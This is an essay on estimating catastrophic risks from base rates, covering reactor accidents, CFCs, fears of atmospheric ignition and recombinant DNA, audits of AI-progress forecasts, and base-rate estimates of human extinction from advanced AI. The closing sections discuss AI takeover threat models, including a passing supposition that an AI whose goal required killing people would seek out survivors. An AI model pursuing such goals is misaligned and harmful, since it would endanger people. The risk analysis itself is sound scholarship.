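Reactor cores have since melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. At the rate given in the study, the expected number of accidents in that time would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. But the size of the discrepancy depends on which accidents are counted.

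| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the study's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima only | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| All three sites | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| All five reactors | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 |
| The first two accidents only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) note in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that people count the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as either one event or three. Counting three, along with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, gives a total of five, which is the natural number to compare with an estimated rate per reactor. But the same tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence that the estimate was too low.

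Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the risk in 1975 may have been ten times the study's figure, because the first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. This comparison is less fair, since a count that stops soon after an accident tends to give a high rate.

The causes of these accidents also partly support the study. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept the operators from understanding what was happening, a problem the analysts had not included. At Chernobyl, the operators took dangerous actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Only Fukushima had a known type of cause, and some people dispute even that. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate, so its analysts may have been roughly right about the dangers they listed. As an estimate of the total risk, their figure was still several times too low, as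 the experiments with incomplete fault trees would suggest.

What the study predicted is also disputed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that it put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. All four rates in the table fall inside that range, but a forecast that covers a hundredfold range is hard to prove wrong. The comparison also includes Chernobyl, a Soviet-designed reactor, although the study examined only American reactors.

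Sornette and colleagues explain why such analyses tend to give low figures. Analysts usually study one reactor at a time, in isolation from its surroundings, and assume the plant has a good safety culture. They include operators' unintentional errors but not deliberate violations. They also discard combinations of failures that look too improbable to matter. An earthquake or flood can invalidate several of these assumptions at once by damaging neighbouring reactors and the surrounding area along with the plant's own equipment.

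Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that three or five accidents are too few for firm conclusions, so they also examined smaller ones. They used a list of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, so incidents at least ten times as costly were about a fifth as common. The corresponding curve from 1970s safety analyses falls much faster, and for losses above a billion dollars it gives a frequency about a hundred times too low.

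They propose that accidents grow by escalation. If each stage of an accident has a one in five chance of leading to another that is ten times as costly, about one accident in five reaches the second stage and one in 25 the third, which produces the observed pattern. Better barriers between the stages would make large losses much rarer compared with small ones. After Chernobyl, incidents became about 70% less frequent, but the proportion that grew into large ones did not change significantly. The hundredfold gap is less certain than this pattern, because the incidents come from many kinds of nuclear facility while the 1970s curve describes 100 power reactors.

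The zero-count formulas would have overestimated the risk, whereas the fault trees gave a figure four to seven times too low. Assuming 1,000 reactor-years of experience worldwide by 1975 and no qualifying core melt, Laplace's rule would have given about 1 in 1,000 for the next reactor-year, three to five times the later rate. Jeffreys's formula would have given 1 in 2,000, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times the later rate. Both approaches came within about a factor of seven of that rate, and an estimate between them would have been better than either.

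Benjamin and colleagues advise engineers to add a margin to the known risk for dangers they have missed. The margin ranges from about the same size as the known risk, for an existing design developed cautiously, to nine times the known risk, for a new technology built in a great hurry. They derived these margins mainly from spacecraft and chose programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, so the margins may be too large for technologies in general.

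### A harm nobody had listed

Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930. Earlier refrigerants could poison people or catch fire, and CFCs did neither. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. For more than 40 years, CFCs had an excellent safety record on the dangers that people thought to check.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. The gases last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to another oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first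 clear signal for action to 1974, though it adds that some people think there were important earlier clues.

A forecaster in 1973 who counted 43 years without serious harm could have used the continuous-time rule to estimate a 19% chance (10/53) of such harm in the next ten years. That is not a low figure, but the count behind it was wrong because CFCs were already accumulating in the air and nobody was looking for their effect on ozone. A zero count is evidence only if someone would have noticed the event, which requires observers who both survive it and measure the right thing.

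Molina and Rowland identified the danger but not its full extent. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. The models of the time had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds in the polar stratosphere. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, and the cuts prevented much greater ozone losses.

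Replacing CFCs also created a risk that few people would have foreseen. Benjamin and colleagues report that NASA stopped using Freon, a brand of CFC, to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then struck the shuttle, and the estimated risk of losing it rose by about 80%. A piece of foam later destroyed *Columbia*, though the change did not necessarily cause that accident.

One useful base rate is how often a widely used chemical turns out to cause a serious harm that nobody had suspected. The European Environment Agency's report on 14 hazards, including CFCs, asbestos and radiation, cannot be used to estimate it, because the report covers only cases in which early warnings went unheeded and does not count the chemicals that proved harmless.

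### Two catastrophes that did not happen

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would produce heat unprecedented on Earth. That heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, starting a reaction that could spread through the whole atmosphere. Ord describes how Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk. The physicists immediately did more calculations, which convinced them that the air could not ignite. Teller's first assumptions had made ignition look easier than it was.

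The calculation compares how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast radiation carries it away. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it, and the physicists found that the losses were always greater.

Many accounts say Manhattan Project scientists put the chance of disaster at three in a million. The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said the project would have stopped if the chance had been any higher. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a chance. The number makes more sense as the largest risk Compton would have accepted than as a calculated result, since comparing energy gains and losses does not produce a probability.

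Ord questions whether the chance of a major error in the physicists' 1942 calculation was even below 1%. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the physicists had a strong reason to want the bomb to be safe to test. American weapons scientists later made a serious error over the Castle Bravo test, despite having more time and knowing more about fusion. If the chance of a major error in 1942 was exactly 1%, the chance of ignition given an error would have had to be below 0.03% to keep the total under three in a million. But many errors would not have changed the conclusion. An error in 1942 mattered only if it hid a self-sustaining reaction, whereas the Castle Bravo error only made a bomb more powerful than expected.

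Base rates would have been almost useless in deciding whether to test the first atomic bomb. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. After some 500 atmospheric explosions without ignition, it still gives a 0.2% chance for the next one, more than 600 times Compton's limit of three in a million. Physicists used theory to address the fear of ignition, and the explosions since then have added very little evidence.

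The fear about recombinant DNA is harder to assess. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them.

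A forecaster at Asilomar could have applied the continuous-time rule to the two years since the first such bacteria were made and put the chance of an epidemic within the next ten years at 10/12, or 83%. No epidemic occurred. That is only weak evidence about what would have happened without strict precautions, but other evidence suggests the danger was small. Researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, and laboratories worldwide have used the technique ever since without causing an epidemic. The precautions limited the risk until this evidence was available. The evidence does not show that every future use will be safe, because a deliberately modified human virus is a different hazard from a weakened gut bacterium.

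### Counting the false alarms

In a review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments act against dangers that turn out not to exist. They searched for phrases such as "false alarms" and "health scares", interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

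| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against one risk would create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The false alarms were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease and swine flu. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats by a process that does not seem to occur in people. The corn disease returned in 1971, as officials had expected, but did much less damage than the year before.

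The four false alarms make up less than 5% of the 88 cases, but that is not the share of alarms that are false. If only the real risks and the false alarms are counted, one case in eight was false. The 32 unsettled cases, which include mobile phones and genetically modified organisms, could change that figure a great deal. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is among the 11 cases without regulation, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. It is certainly an example of people overestimating a danger, but not of excessive regulation.

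The standard for a real risk was also easier to meet. Acid rain qualified because it had damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests, although most American forests showed no known harm. This standard is reasonable for studying regulation but too generous for studying forecasts, because a warning of widespread destruction would count as correct even if the damage turned out to be slight.

The way the cases were collected limits the result even more. Most came from a few books and reports by critics of health scares and regulation. The review therefore shows that these critics seldom had a good case, but it can't show what share of all warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. But the ignored dangers came from a separate collection that the agency had chosen for that purpose, and the two lists were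 assembled too differently to calculate a ratio from them.

In one of the four false alarms, officials expected too much harm because they relied on past cases. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the deadly strain of 1918, and one died. Until then, every known new strain had caused a major epidemic. If the record consisted of the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, Laplace's rule gives a 4/5 chance that the next new strain would cause another, but the virus never came back. In earlier decades, a strain that died out after infecting a few people would probably have gone unnoticed, so the record probably contained only strains that spread.

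In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It stopped the programme because a rare nerve disease was more common among those vaccinated. Starting the programme could have been sensible even if officials had thought an epidemic unlikely. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, and the vaccine programme had a budget of $135 million. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, a 3.5% chance of a pandemic would have justified the money. A precaution that proves unnecessary is therefore poor evidence that anyone overestimated the risk.

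### Scoring errors in both directions

A fair study would start with a list of new technologies, including ones that nobody worried about, chosen without regard to what happened later. Researchers would record what people at the time said about the dangers of each and then check the outcomes. A study that starts from disasters will miss false alarms, and one that starts from warnings will miss harms that no one predicted, such as the Antarctic ozone hole. Allan Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) would miss unpredicted harms because it starts from fears about technology raised between 1948 and 1971. No study of technological catastrophes seems to meet the full standard.

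Researchers have more often checked forecasts about which technologies people will build. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel of experts assembled by Richard Albright later judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic on the whole, unlike the physicists who doubted the atomic bomb. But this test can only measure excess optimism, because a list of expected innovations omits the inventions that Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee.

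## How forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

A forecasting tournament can reveal errors in both directions, because the organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was about threats to humanity. It produced the estimates of 3% and 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Many of its other questions concerned events only a few years away, and some of those had answers by 2025.

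### The tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online, with superforecasters and experts in separate teams. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate, and everyone made individual forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

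The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2030. They could not wait until 2100 to pay prizes for the others, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations of forecasts.

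Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not change either side's views much.

### Results by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about tests of AI. Three were about MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each question.

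| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures a 1 in 500 chance. But the same improvements in language models raised every score, so the results are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

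In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by mid-2022. The actual score was 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasts were too low again in the follow-up contest, and AI experts did even worse.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

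Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in each of these cases, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. A general tendency to expect little change would explain this pattern better than a specific failure to foresee progress in new technology, but six questions are too few to establish this.

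### No change or a continuing trend

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule.

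The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, direct air capture was already removing about 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. The same rule would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark. The comparison combines questions on many subjects, so the no-change rule's overall success does not make it a good way to forecast AI.

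Both rules are outside views, because neither requires knowing how a technology works, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. A steady trend may lead to an event that has never happened, and a forecaster who only counts past occurrences will miss the trend.

Forecasters who extend a trend also have to choose a scale. Suppose a test score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A straight line adds two points a year and gives 10% three years later, while repeated doubling gives 32%. Benjamin Todd, who took part in a later forecasting panel, thinks some of his own forecasts were too slow because he used the wrong scale. He explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. This scale also fails eventually, because scores cannot keep doubling all the way to 100%.

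Some changes are too abrupt for either scale. The best-known language models scored 0% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020 and 5% in 2024. Many people expected meaningful progress to take years, but OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% in December 2024.

Trend extrapolation has done better at predicting when AI would match skilled human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to pass the best humans in 2026 or 2027. In February 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to a summary that called superforecasters "bullish" about when AI would beat them. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that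 AI could not compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true at the time. He says he had also doubted whether language models were the right tool, because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but this inside-view reasoning was a worse guide than the trend.

### Whether base rates caused the errors

Only one of the four AI questions in the tournament was about a kind of event that had never happened. No AI had won an Olympiad gold medal, and both groups thought this the least likely of the four outcomes. For the other three questions, forecasters could extrapolate from language models' existing scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

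Counting past failures does not explain the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast. Three Olympiads were held from the end of the tournament through July 2025. The table shows the chance of an AI gold medal in at least one of them, calculated with the formulas for a record with no successes.

| Olympiads counted as failures | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, since researchers made gold a formal challenge for AI in 2019 | 43% | 1.0% |
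| 63, since the first Olympiad in 1959 | 4.5% | 0.8% |

Laplace's rule gives nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, even with the absurd choice to count all the Olympiads held before computers could attempt the problems as failures. To get below 2.3%, a forecaster has to start with a low first-trial probability, based on a judgment about how hard the task is or on the records of other ambitious projects. If superforecasters anchored on a base rate, it was one for difficult technology in general.

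In their written rationales, teams that expected slow progress argued that "scaling laws", the regular improvements that come from giving models more data and computing power, might stop holding. Teams that expected fast progress argued that the laws might continue to hold. The optimists therefore took the outside view on this point, because they were extending a trend that the sceptics proposed a reason to abandon.

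Sceptics also pointed out that predictions of advanced AI had a poor record, while others replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Both were right, because people had been predicting human-level AI too early since the 1950s, but recent forecasts of test scores had been too low. Those recent forecasts were clearly the closer reference class for a question about MATH in 2024.

Anchoring was clearest in the tournament's question about the cost of training the most expensive AI system. Participants who expected less than $40 million by 2024 made a no-change forecast, arguing that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. But they also argued that recent growth was unsustainable and that large companies were cutting costs, which are inside-view reasons to expect a trend to end. Experts began with much higher forecasts than superforecasters, but the discussion persuaded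 them to lower their forecasts. This moved them away from the right answer, since OpenAI's chief executive later said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million.

In their rationales, some forecasters relied on a record of little change when a trend was available, and others saw the trend but argued against following it. This supports a narrower criticism than the claim that base rates made people underestimate AI. The rationales don't show how much each mistake mattered, because people may write down reasons that did not determine their numbers. An experiment that assigned some forecasters to use trends and others to use zero counts would provide better evidence.

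### Later panels

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd, a panel member, compared some of the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026. The comparison includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. It also includes the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses to measure the length of software task a model can complete 80% of the time. Length here means the hours of work a skilled person would need.

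| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Most below 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Average well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
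| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five results were higher than forecast, and the errors on test scores had not shrunk three years after the first tournament. These five questions may not be typical, because the panel has also asked about robotics, security and the wider economy. For example, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

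Forecasts of time horizons show how people can err while following a trend. When the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) began on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

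These forecasters plainly expected progress to continue. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of a similar METR measure, with a 50% success rate, at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Starting from 1.5 hours with 255 days left in 2026, the older rate gives 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the newer one gives 5.6 hours. The panel's medians match the older rate almost exactly. Todd expected 6 hours, and in October that still seemed on track.

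The match could be a coincidence, but Todd describes making the same kind of mistake in early 2025. It was unclear then whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was sensible because short bursts of progress often fade, but the faster progress continued.

Forecasts about mathematical research were much less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium list was about 2054. The list contains seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

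The survey result of 2054 looks like an estimate from a zero count. The prizes were almost 25 years old in December 2024 and no AI had won one, so the continuous-time rule gives an even chance by about 2049. That count has the same fault as the 5,000-year count for the atomic bomb, because for nearly all of those years no AI could do serious mathematics. But the researchers may have reached their date in other ways. Todd did not use a count when he gave only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He thought solving problems with known answers might be a long way from having original ideas.

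Forecasters have revised their views upward, superforecasters more than experts. The panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median superforecaster now expects an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, so the cause of their error then does not seem to be a permanent feature of how they forecast.

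### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts of AI have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

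Forecasters can overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another in the same year. One forecast was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about half.

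Greenblatt had thought it plausible that METR's 50% time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, because he expected a large expansion of reinforcement learning, a training method, to produce a jump. The time horizon did not reach eight hours, although progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate. Extrapolating the trend was again more accurate than a forecast based on causes.

The most famous predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among the five predictions settled by September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei was too early in predicting that AI would write 90% of code, as was Sam Altman in predicting that it would join the workforce. The site collects the "loudest" predictions,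 which are likely to be extreme, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts. A missed deadline can also be a small error. Todd found that developments company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. A 2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong.

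Over the past 18 months, AI has advanced faster than most panels expected and somewhat more slowly than the fastest detailed scenario. Averaging the panels' forecasts with that scenario's would have been more accurate than using the panels' alone on most of the measures in the table, though not on SWE-bench.

### Changing dates for powerful AI

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research have moved both later and earlier. After *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers to 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his to about 2032, according to FutureSearch (2026), a company that contributed to the forecast. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,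 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

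Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and his co-authors calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. But METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2, and the model's failure would look much less serious.

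Most of the methods behind the new dates extend recent trends. For example, a straight-line projection of the current rate of progress gives July or September 2027, and a projection of the speedup researchers report from using AI gives mid-2028. These trends are short, and researchers may overstate how much AI helps them. The methods are still outside views, and they produce some of the earliest dates any forecasters have published.

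Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, also reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The November revision shows that the evidence from 2026 surprised forecasters who follow the field closely. It is too early to tell whether the earlier dates were wrong, because the milestones have not yet arrived.

Other forecasters still expect a much longer wait. In the spring 2026 panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered before the results of the summer and autumn, and its definition is strict: AI would have to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even so, differences in definition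 do not easily explain a gap of two decades.

### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

These results all concern what AI can do, how much people use it or when it will reach some level of ability, so they don't test forecasts of catastrophe. A superforecaster who predicted the Olympiad gold medal years too late could still be right that people will keep powerful AI under control, even if an expert who foresaw the medal disagrees. Rapid progress also does little to settle the two groups' disagreement about extinction, since both already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100.

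The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions measure one person's skill only roughly, so the test could have missed a modest correlation. But the result doesn't support dismissing the superforecasters' low estimates of risk because of their errors about MATH, or trusting those estimates because superforecasters usually predict well.

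Participants with higher reciprocal scores, who were better at predicting other people's answers, gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The institute suggests that their estimates might deserve more weight, but adds that superforecasters scored well because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than judgment.

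More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9 to 1. The question about catastrophe will almost certainly be less useful for comparing the two groups. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, and AI experts put it at 0.35%. If it does not happen, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.003 to 1.

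## Base-rate estimates of catastrophe from advanced AI

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so any base rate for one has to come from other kinds of event. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected figures from several kinds of event that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble, including dangerous inventions, asteroid strikes and the spread of humans to new continents. Freitas-Groff assumed that someone would build superhuman AGI and estimated the chance that human extinction would follow.

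### Inventions that once looked dangerous

Freitas-Groff selected inventions from a historical timeline that an observer might have feared would cause something like extinction. None of them has done so. To estimate a probability from this count of zero, Freitas-Groff used Jeffreys's formula, 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of selected inventions.

The table shows three ways of counting the inventions and the value of n each one implies. The last column gives the highest risk per invention that would still leave a 1% chance of seeing no extinctions.

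| What counts as a trial | n | Chance of extinction within ten years | Highest compatible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Each distinct category of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| A number based on the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening | 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

The 50-year estimates are slightly higher, from 0.6% to 6.3%, presumably because some of the inventions are less than 50 years old and so aren't counted. It is debatable whether the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb are one invention or two, just as it is debatable what counts as a draw from Bostrom's urn.

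The prior matters even more than the count. Jeffreys's prior gives the first threatening invention a 50% chance of causing extinction, which few people would accept. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and one virtual success, all three counts give a probability between 0.09% and 0.10%. Freitas-Groff expected the published estimates to be too high, both because of Jeffreys's prior and because they ignore humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggested treating them as a rough upper bound. But they can only be an upper bound for a typical threatening invention. If AI is much more dangerous than the others, their record does not limit its risk.

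### Other extinction threats and more capable species

The estimates are far lower for other threats to human survival, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Their weighted average is 0.0054% over 50 years, or about 1 in 18,600. The highest, 0.056%, is for bioterrorism, and comes from extending a power law to eight billion deaths.

AI is comparable to these threats in that people argue it could kill everyone. Extinction would also be difficult in each case, since almost every human would have to die at around the same time. But unlike an asteroid, an AI system with a goal that required killing people might look for survivors, so Freitas-Groff thought these figures were probably too low for AI.

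Using the arrival of a more capable species as the base rate gives much higher figures. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out in the millennia after humans reached their part of the world. The table shows how the estimate changes with the definition of "more capable species".

| More capable species | Share of other species lost |
|---|---|
| Humans | 50% of megafauna |
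| An average great ape, counting humans | 6.3% of megafauna |
| An average primate, counting humans | 0.11% of megafauna |
| A predatory mammal brought to an island | 0.58% of bird species |

The second and third rows divide the human figure by eight and by 450, because Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by other apes or monkeys. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, which supports counting the other apes and monkeys. But humans are the most intelligent of these species, and superhuman AI would be more intelligent still, so humans may be the closest comparison.

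The 50% figure also comes from a single trial, however many species it covers, because all the extinctions followed the spread of one species. The figure depends on looking only at very large animals. For mammals as a whole, the projected loss over the next century is about 16%.

These extinctions took tens of thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much of that damage AI could do in 50 years. It could do almost none if AI changes the world no faster than a new species does, but all of it if the pace depends on how much computation an intelligent being has performed. The study gives each assumption half the weight, so its apparent base rate depends partly on a guess about causes.

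Humans wiped out an estimated 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff likens this to the fear that AI might become superhuman too quickly for people to adapt. The analogy suggests that speed matters, but it can't show how fast AI will improve.

### Averaging the reference classes

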